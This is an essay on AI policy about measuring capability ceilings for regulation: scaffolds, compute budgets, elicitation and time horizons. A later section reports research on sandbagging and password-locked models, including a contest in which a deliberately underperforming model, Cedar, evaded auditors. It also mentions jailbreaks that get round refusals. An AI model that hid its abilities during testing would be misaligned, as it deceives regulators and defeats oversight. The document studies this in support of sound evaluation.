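A law forbidding any model that scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would allow Astra with the Standard harness but ban it with the Provider Adapter, so the law would have to specify which scaffold to use in testing.

If a limit names a standard scaffold, every developer faces the same test and can run it before releasing a model. But the result may understate what the model does for ordinary customers, who use it with better software. Testing with the best known scaffold measures the actual risk more closely, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for dangerous abilities. Programmers keep writing better scaffolds, though. Under this rule, Opus 5 would have been legal at 30.16% and illegal as soon as someone confirmed the score that Strands Agents claims, even though Anthropic had not changed the model.

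One compromise would be to test each model with the settings its developer uses in its products, as OpenAI recommends. But OpenAI recommended this when it wanted a higher score. If scores were capped, it would want a lower one, and it could sell the model with weak settings until the inspection was over.

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means acting before a model reaches the level of ability that causes concern. They point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts. A buffer works well if lawmakers know roughly how much a better scaffold will add. In the example above, a buffer of 10 points would lower the limit to 70%, and Astra would still score below it on the Standard harness. At the low reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter added 80 points, and a buffer that large would lower the limit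 to zero.

Regulators withdraw medicines when new side effects are discovered, even though the pills haven't changed. A model could lose its licence in the same way if testing with a better scaffold shows that it exceeds the limit. The law could set dates for retesting with the best public scaffolds and give developers time to withdraw a model that fails, instead of making them criminally liable as soon as someone else publishes a better scaffold. This works only while the developer controls the weights, because it can't recall published copies.

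A legislature could instead hold the person who adds the software responsible, since that person creates the forbidden combination. But enhancements are cheap enough for many people to make. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use their models and block risky enhancements, which again requires customers to access the model through the developer's own service.

The dilemma would matter less if models stopped needing elaborate scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that developers now train models to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which scaffolds used to handle. A strong model with a basic coding scaffold then tends to catch up with a weaker one with a specialized scaffold.

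Other evidence suggests that this process is incomplete. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce, without a scaffold, what another model did with one. Models of the same size still did worse, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6 Sol still benefits from procedures its developers supply, even though it has the information and tools to work them out. A small change to the agent's prompt that was not specific to any game also raised its average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups tested, at a higher running cost.

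## Does a limit hold if more computing time buys a higher score?

Many scaffolds raise a score by making the model do more work on each task, and anyone willing to pay for more computing can do the same. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Researchers usually measure it in tokens or dollars.

A model can use extra computing time in three main ways. It can reason for longer before it answers, or keep testing and correcting its work. It can attempt the same task many times from scratch and have a checker pick the best attempt. It can also run as several copies that divide the task between them. Ten agents working for an hour use about as much computing as one agent working for ten hours, but they may finish sooner.

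### What fifty attempts can buy

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 50, the chance that at least one answer is right is about 92%. But that helps only if something can recognize the right answer. A person who picks one of the fifty answers at random is still right only 5% of the time. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either if the model makes the same mistake in twenty attempts and gets the right answer in two or three.

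An inspector also can't put a benchmark average into this formula. A model that averages 5% might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of the benchmark and no chance of solving the rest. Fifty attempts at each problem would then solve almost all of the solvable half, for a score of about 50%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's score rises when it gets more attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt. With 250 attempts per problem and automatic tests to check them, it solved 56%, while the best system then available solved 43% in a single attempt. Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set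 and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

Extra attempts helped much less on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. A small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts each, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when a majority vote or a second model that scored the answers had to select one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

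An inspector therefore has to decide what a system may use to check its attempts. If a problem counts as solved when any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's tests, the system is relying on those tests to find the correct attempt, and a customer with a new problem doesn't have them. Some tasks don't need such tests because the user can check the result directly. A hacker, for example, can usually see whether an attack has worked.

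### Scores at different prices

More computing time raised the score of a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which ARC Prize tested in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560, by ARC Prize's latest estimate. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so these scores apply only to the preview.

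The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the company Irregular in March 2026. The paper reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Even with the larger budget, a run cost only about $10 on average.

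AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every 25-fold increase in tokens added another 25 points, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI also runs larger exercises called cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated, undefended company network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, and that still larger budgets would probably have helped. An inspector who stopped every run at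 10 million tokens would have concluded that neither model could complete the attack.

A test with a small token budget understates a model's ability on long tasks before short ones. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. For a frontier model in 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks it could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget can understate progress.

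The score on FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, also depends on how much money can be spent. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used roughly half the real rate, and the failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. Astra also solved a third problem, which dates from 1931, but they did not count it because it cost $405.

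Because of the pricing error, one can work out what the same run would have scored under other limits.

| Spending limit per problem | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| $230 | 1 of 68 | 1.5% |
| $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| $500 | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |

These figures are approximate because the tool that showed Astra its remaining budget also used the wrong prices, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right ones.

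Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the scored run. The cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 solved problems by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI may have used a better model, a larger budget or both, so the list is weak evidence about how much a larger budget alone helps.

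A system's score on a test depends on how much is spent on computing time. If the score is still rising at the highest spending tested, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do. A law that banned any system able to solve 4% of the Erdős problems would allow Astra at $300 per problem and forbid it at $500.

The comparison with humans needs a budget on both sides:

s(t, B) > h(t, H) + m

The earlier comparison used the system's score s, the experts' score h and a required lead m. This version adds the system's computing budget B and the experts' working hours H. If the law doesn't specify B and H, two honest inspectors can choose different values and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

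### Whose budget?

The simplest choice is a fixed sum, such as the $300 in FrontierMath Erdős. Everyone can know it in advance and repeat the test. But how much computing a sum buys depends on the price, and ARC Prize had to guess the price of o3. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the foundation first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and later that it possibly cost $30,000. Its latest figure is $4,560. Under a limit of $10,000 per puzzle, the run's score of 87.5% would have counted at first, then not counted, then counted again, although the computation was the same.

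Developers also set their own prices. If a company doubled the price of its model, an inspector with a fixed budget could buy only half as much computing time, and the model's score might drop below the legal limit.

A limit measured in tokens avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such a limit for another set of unsolved problems, with four attempts per problem and up to a million output tokens per attempt. But large models use more computation per token than small ones, and newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work. Counting computing operations would be better, though an outside inspector would need information about the model that companies seldom publish.

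Another option is to set the system's budget at the cost of hiring a human expert for the same task. This suits a law about AI that outperforms people at their jobs, because an employer would compare the same two costs. If a task takes a security expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the system's budget is $2,000. That would pay for 200 runs at the average cost AISI reported. If each run independently had a 5% chance of success, the system would almost certainly succeed at least once.

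For the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same rule would have set o3's budget at only $5, so neither of its scores would have counted. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost five times as much as human labour, which would have raised the budget to $25, still a dollar less than o3's cheaper run cost. The rule also sets no budget for problems that no human has solved. And a criminal or a government may be willing to pay far more than an expert's wage for a successful attack.

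If the ceiling is meant to prevent such an attack, the relevant budget is the most a dangerous actor could pay. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that both ends of the curve matter for policy, because scores at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could achieve and scores at low budgets indicate how many people could misuse the system.

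Regulators could rarely afford to test a model with as much computing time as a wealthy user could buy. The larger o3 run cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles. If a state could spend $1 million on a single operation, testing 100 tasks five times each, with that budget for every attempt, would cost up to $500 million. An inspector would have to run cheaper tests and extrapolate. AISI is developing methods for this, but they would have to predict successes that appear only late in a run, and a developer facing a ban would surely dispute the prediction.

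### How long do high costs last?

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that test-time compute, like a better scaffold, weakens rules based on training compute. He notes that parts of the European Union's AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that a Californian law sets the threshold at 10^26. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, is given 10,000 times as much test-time compute and performs like one trained with 10^27.

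Ord's example fits a rough estimate he cites from earlier research, that ten times as much test-time compute improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. Since 10,000 is four factors of ten, 10,000 times as much test-time compute would match between 81 and 10,000 times as much training compute, a range that includes the factor of 1,000 his example needs. At the low end, however, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the Californian threshold.

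Someone who wanted help with a single dangerous project could pay for 100,000 times as much compute on that project alone.

Ord does not conclude that legislators should abandon training thresholds. Models trained with the most compute can also benefit from extra test-time compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. He recommends that regulators also test what models can do with a large amount of test-time compute.

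He also expects high running costs to make the arrival of powerful AI less disruptive. If a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments time to study the systems before they spread.

Epoch AI doubts that this period would last long. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a related essay, in which Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. Users pay for those outputs every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI agrees with much of this but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

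For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold over a full year. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly.

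The two positions can be reconciled, because the newest abilities can remain expensive while last year's become cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models.

If a ceiling is tested with a fixed budget, the rate at which the cost of a task falls determines when the ability to do it becomes illegal. Suppose AI can first do a forbidden task at a cost of $50,000, and the legal test allows $1,000 per system. If costs fall tenfold a year, the task will cost $500 after two years, which is within the test budget. If they fall fivefold a year, it will still cost $2,000 after two years and will come within the budget during the third.

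Part of the fall comes from new models, which the regulator would test anyway. But faster chips and more efficient software also make existing models cheaper to run. A system could therefore pass its inspection and exceed the limit a year later, because the same $1,000 would pay for more attempts.

### Where more spending stops helping

The choice of budget matters less on tasks where the score levels off. If a system scores 60% at $10, $100 and $1,000, an inspector can use any of the three. McFadyen and colleagues looked for such plateaus by testing six models on five benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. They also included data from two AISI hacking tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one of two conditions they learned whether each answer was correct.

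Scores on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (a test of computer tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions) kept rising well beyond the usual compute budgets. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little where feedback is weak.

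In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents scored higher on Cybench, a test of attacking computer systems, when more money was spent on running them. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other runs. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models became less accurate on some tasks as they reasoned for longer, although the researchers had to design tasks to produce this effect, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests.

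Very long runs bring diminishing returns too. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. They rated the solutions with Elo points, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The best of ten fresh attempts rates exactly 400 points higher than a single attempt, because the best of all eleven results is ten times as likely to come from the ten as from the single one.

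Some of the agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but all of them gained less at the largest budgets, so starting again would have been a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. A law that specified only the total number of tokens would still leave the inspector to decide how to divide them among sessions.

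People's progress slowed less than the agents' progress did, as in RE-Bench. On a past programming contest, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook agents whose scores had levelled off.

A statute could use these plateaus instead of setting a fixed budget. The inspector would keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row added less than one point, then take the last score as the measure of the system's ability. AISI is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks.

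This rule would work well for HealthBench, but a flat curve can result from the test set-up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor handling of long conversations can stop a model from using its budget. Ord adds that companies keep finding ways to use more compute before performance levels off. An inspection of hacking ability might also take a very long time, because the curve on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens.

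## How much ability can a test miss?

Even when extra computing time no longer raises a model's score, the score can understate the model's ability, because the test's prompts may not bring out everything it can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and a model's latent ability is what it could do under the best elicitation. The bills before Congress cover what a system can do or could easily be changed to do, so they concern latent ability, but an inspector can observe only how the system performs.

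### Performance and competence

Psychologists have the same difficulty with babies and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies evidently know that unsupported objects fall, because when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones. Yet babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They may drop them only because they can't control their hands well.

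Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, and recommends removing similar obstacles when comparing people with machines. One such obstacle is that an image-recognition program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can answer more freely.

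In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They define trying without assuming that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers in the question change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

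The definition also explains why a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Developers train chatbots not to write hate speech, yet users often find prompts that get around this training. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training leaves the ability in place but makes the model less likely to try.

### A model that needs one lesson

Suppose a model fails every question of some kind. Engineers then train it further on one worked example, and it answers most new questions of that kind correctly. It is unclear whether the model had the ability before the extra training.

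One of Firestone's examples helps here, although his distinction doesn't settle the question. People who speak only English lack the knowledge to understand Mandarin, but they could acquire it with lessons. If someone understood Mandarin after hearing a single translated sentence, we would suspect that they had learned it earlier, since one sentence can't teach a language. Similarly, the one-lesson model probably already had the ability, because one example contains far too little information to teach it.

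Harding and Sharadin reach a similar result less directly. They treat any further training as producing a new model, so the trained model's success isn't strictly the original's. But if the further training took very little computing compared with the original training, they accept that success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

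*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) would instead classify the one-lesson model as lacking the ability. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This classification is reasonable if users can only send prompts, but it could mislead a regulator if users can also train the model.

### Why failures prove less than successes

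Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An inspector who finds such a prompt has shown that the ability exists. To show that it doesn't exist, the inspector would have to rule out every other prompt and setting as well. If s(M, e) is the score of model M with elicitation method e, its latent ability is the highest score that any method would produce:

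A(M) = max over all e of s(M, e)

Leaving aside luck and memorized answers, every score an inspector measures is a lower bound on A(M). A lower bound can show that a system is over a limit, but showing that it is under the limit requires an upper bound, which must also cover methods that nobody has tried.

One failure is very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the cause may be ambiguous wording, chance or a marking error.

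Many failures are better evidence than one, but only about the method the inspector used. If a model fails 300 independent attempts with the same prompt, an inspector can be 95% confident that its chance of success with that prompt is below about 1%. But if the chance is 1%, anyone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats ability as a probability and separates tasks a model practically never solves from those it solves reliably. No number of failures can prove that the probability is zero, and a different prompt might raise it to 90%.

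### Training a model to pass

Inspectors can get closer to an upper bound by trying much harder to make the model succeed. S. 2938, the bill before the U.S. Congress, would require the testing programme to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) expected in the real world. The bill also calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Expert prompting still gives only a lower bound, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks.

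Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, is a stronger check for hidden ability. If a model still fails after engineers have trained it on good answers, it is less likely to have a hidden ability. To fine-tune a model, the inspector needs access to its weights or to a service that trains it. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy request the weights.

To find out how much ability fine-tuning misses, researchers need models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

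| Training material | Ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Good answers to programming and mathematics problems | most of it, often from one example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | most of it, from a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a weaker model | often far less than the full ability |
| Only a signal for right or wrong | most of it in programming, but less in mathematics, where the locked model started out very weak |

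Even in the multiple-choice result, training seems to have recovered an ability the model already had rather than taught it a new one. The correct letters for 512 four-option questions contain 1,024 bits of information, the same as 128 characters of text. They could hardly have taught the model the answers to the roughly 3,000 other questions the researchers tested it on.

The weaker result with poor answers is more worrying for a ceiling on superhuman AI, because people can't write demonstrations of work that no person can do. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a hidden ability exceeds that of the human demonstrators. They also say their result weakens the conclusions of evaluations like one Anthropic published in 2024, which trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of the same model. Training with only a right-or-wrong signal needs no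 demonstrations, but it can reward the model only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself.

These experiments used small models and a simple password lock, usually added at the end of training. In a toy experiment that included the lock from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as many examples. Naturally hidden abilities might depend on context in more complicated ways. The method also doesn't show what a model could do with new tools or a better scaffold.

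### Underperforming on purpose

The successor experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was a contest between two teams from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. The paper cites evidence that current models can sometimes recognize a test, behave differently during it and lower their performance to that of a weaker system. A model could sandbag because of its own reasoning or careless training, or because a developer deliberately trained it to. A ceiling would give developers a motive to do this, as emissions limits did for Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from official tests.

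Ordinary elicitation failures vary from test to test, so a regulator who runs many tests has a fair chance of catching an ability that one of them missed. But sandbagging can lower all the scores together, perhaps to just below the legal limit. In that case, even a large number of tests that agree wouldn't establish an upper bound on the model's ability.

In the contest, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team had to identify those two. The second team worked for 160 hours and could read the models' answers, try prompts and examine internal signals, but it classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, one of the two that underperformed on purpose, writing, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

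Cedar's mistakes when sandbagging looked genuine. One question listed a clarinet, a flute, five trombones and several other things, including chairs, and asked how many were musical instruments. Cedar could give the right answer, 11. When sandbagging, it made a numbered list that included the chairs, noted that chairs aren't instruments, and answered 8. A weaker model that couldn't do the task had made a similar list and answered 6.

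Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with such errors. They recommend discarding outputs that aren't attempts at the task, which works for refusals, but a good imitation of a struggling model looks exactly like an attempt. They accept that behaviour alone can't always settle the matter and that researchers may have to look inside the model. In the contest, tools that read internal signals gave some correct warnings but also raised false alarms about honest models.

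Training worked much better. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because they ran out of time to train on every task and the same training improved some honest models. Training a model on tasks where it wasn't underperforming did not restore its hidden ability on tasks where it was. An inspector would therefore need correct examples for every task on the legal list.

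The improvement in honest models makes deception harder to detect. This matters less if the limit covers systems that "can easily be modified", because an inspector can then count what a model does after a little training without deciding whether it deliberately underperformed at first.

Taylor and colleagues also excluded some honest models from certain tests because preparing them for the contest had lowered their scores by about ten points. Nobody could reliably verify that such a model had lost the ability and wasn't hiding it. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities would face the same problem. It could confirm that a model no longer displays an ability, but not that the ability is gone.

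A safety margin could allow for some of what inspectors miss. To estimate how much that is, an agency could hide abilities in models and measure how much of them its inspectors failed to recover. If the inspectors usually came within five points of the full score, the agency could set its working limit at least five points below the legal one. But Taylor and colleagues used only ten models across a trial and the main contest, with a single team of investigators, so they give no error rates. They also warn that abilities hidden behind passwords may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for its own reasons.

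### What would "easily" have to mean?

S. 2938 doesn't define "easily" in the phrase "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit". The phrase applies to autonomy as well as skill, so a model that only answers questions might meet the autonomy condition if a simple scaffold would let it act by itself.

Some limit on modification is essential. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. With enough further training, almost any model could in principle become far more capable, so without the word "easily" the phrase might cover nearly all AI.

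A limit on computing would be the simplest to check. Suppose the law calls a modification easy if it uses no more than 0.1% of the operations in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit would be 10^23. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a modification at the limit would cost about $140,000. A large company could easily afford that, but most individuals could not. Training on one demonstration would use a tiny fraction of the allowed operations. A limit set as a fixed sum of money would be the same for large and small models but, like a fixed test budget, would buy more computing every year.

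Time is harder to define, because finding a modification can take much longer than making it. A password takes a second to type, but someone who doesn't know it might search for years. If "easily" includes every quick change, even those nobody has found, no inspector can establish that a model is lawful. If it includes only changes the inspector knows about, a developer could hide an ability behind a secret password. The law could also count any method known to the developer. S. 2938 already lets the Secretary request training data and detailed information about how the developer trained the model.

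Bringing out an ability that a test missed can also take skill. A few good demonstrations may be enough, but if only a leading virologist could write them, a laboratory could do it easily while most people could not do it at all. Once someone has published the examples or the modified weights, others need much less skill.

A workable definition of an easy modification might allow three engineers four weeks, $100,000 of computing, 1,000 examples and any published method. Inspectors could then try the published methods within that budget and report that none had brought the model above the limit. This would not prove that no easy modification exists, so a legislature would still have to decide whom the remaining doubt should count against.

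The Sanders–Casar ban would also complicate testing, because it forbids developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. If inspectors fine-tuned a model and the result met the law's definition of superintelligence, they would have built a banned system themselves. The statute would need an exemption for official testing, with rules for containing the modified copy and destroying it afterwards. Developers would need the same exemption to check their own models before inspection, because those checks could also break the law.

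## Would a limit on task length work better?

A legislature could avoid weighting dozens of abilities by limiting only the length of the tasks that a system can complete. METR, the organization behind RE-Bench, measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system completes at a given success rate. METR expects a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

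The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a human. The system itself may need only a few minutes. METR (2026) published a clarification in January because many readers take the time horizon to mean how long an AI can work by itself. The time horizon therefore wouldn't directly test the condition in S. 2938 that a system can work autonomously for long stretches.

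### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Seven came from RE-Bench, and nearly all the others came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make an existing program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

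The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on most of the tasks. These professionals averaged about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

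Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best fit the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same step as going from 5 to 10 hours. Epoch AI's capability index uses a curve of the same shape, but it infers a test's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR takes it from the human times.

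The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In METR's first results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the horizon was 289 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%.

These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means even odds, so the odds fall to a quarter of what they were as task length goes from 27 to 289 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386, by 3.42 gives a slope of 0.405 per doubling. This means the model's odds of success fall by a third each time a task gets twice as long.

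Sixteen hours is another 1.73 doublings beyond 289 minutes. The odds of success fall to about 1 to 2, so the curve predicts success on about 33% of 16-hour tasks. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 requires halving 289 minutes more than 11 times, which makes the 99% horizon about seven seconds.

Both results are extrapolations that depend on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores another shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If Opus 4.5 had a half-life of 289 minutes, its chance of success would halve with every additional 289 minutes of task length.

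| Task length in human time | METR's type of curve | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 24% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

The half-life curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes instead of seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

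The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization publishes its estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

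### Why it appeals to rule-makers

A limit of ten hours, measured by how long a task takes a person, is much easier to explain to voters than a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index. Task length also has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage score, which becomes useless once systems approach 100%. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon.

The measure also has an unusually clear trend, rising from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of this rise helped start the campaign by Bengio, Sanders and others for a slowdown in AI development.

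Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
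| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting date. Progress seems to have been faster in recent years, so leaving out the early models shortens the estimated doubling time, but it also leaves fewer models to base the estimate on.

The measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. The enlarged set reduced the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The top row barely changes because METR reused earlier results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of only about 70 days. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest tasks in that benchmark were too low, which made older models look weaker than they were.

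This spread affects how much warning a legislature would have. If the best model has a horizon of five hours and the limit is ten, later models would reach the limit in about three months at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest.

### A limit of ten hours

Suppose a law forbids any system with a 50% time horizon above ten hours. Opus 4.5 would have been legal by METR's central estimate, but the 95% intervals are wide.

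| Model | Method | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged set | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | enlarged set | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
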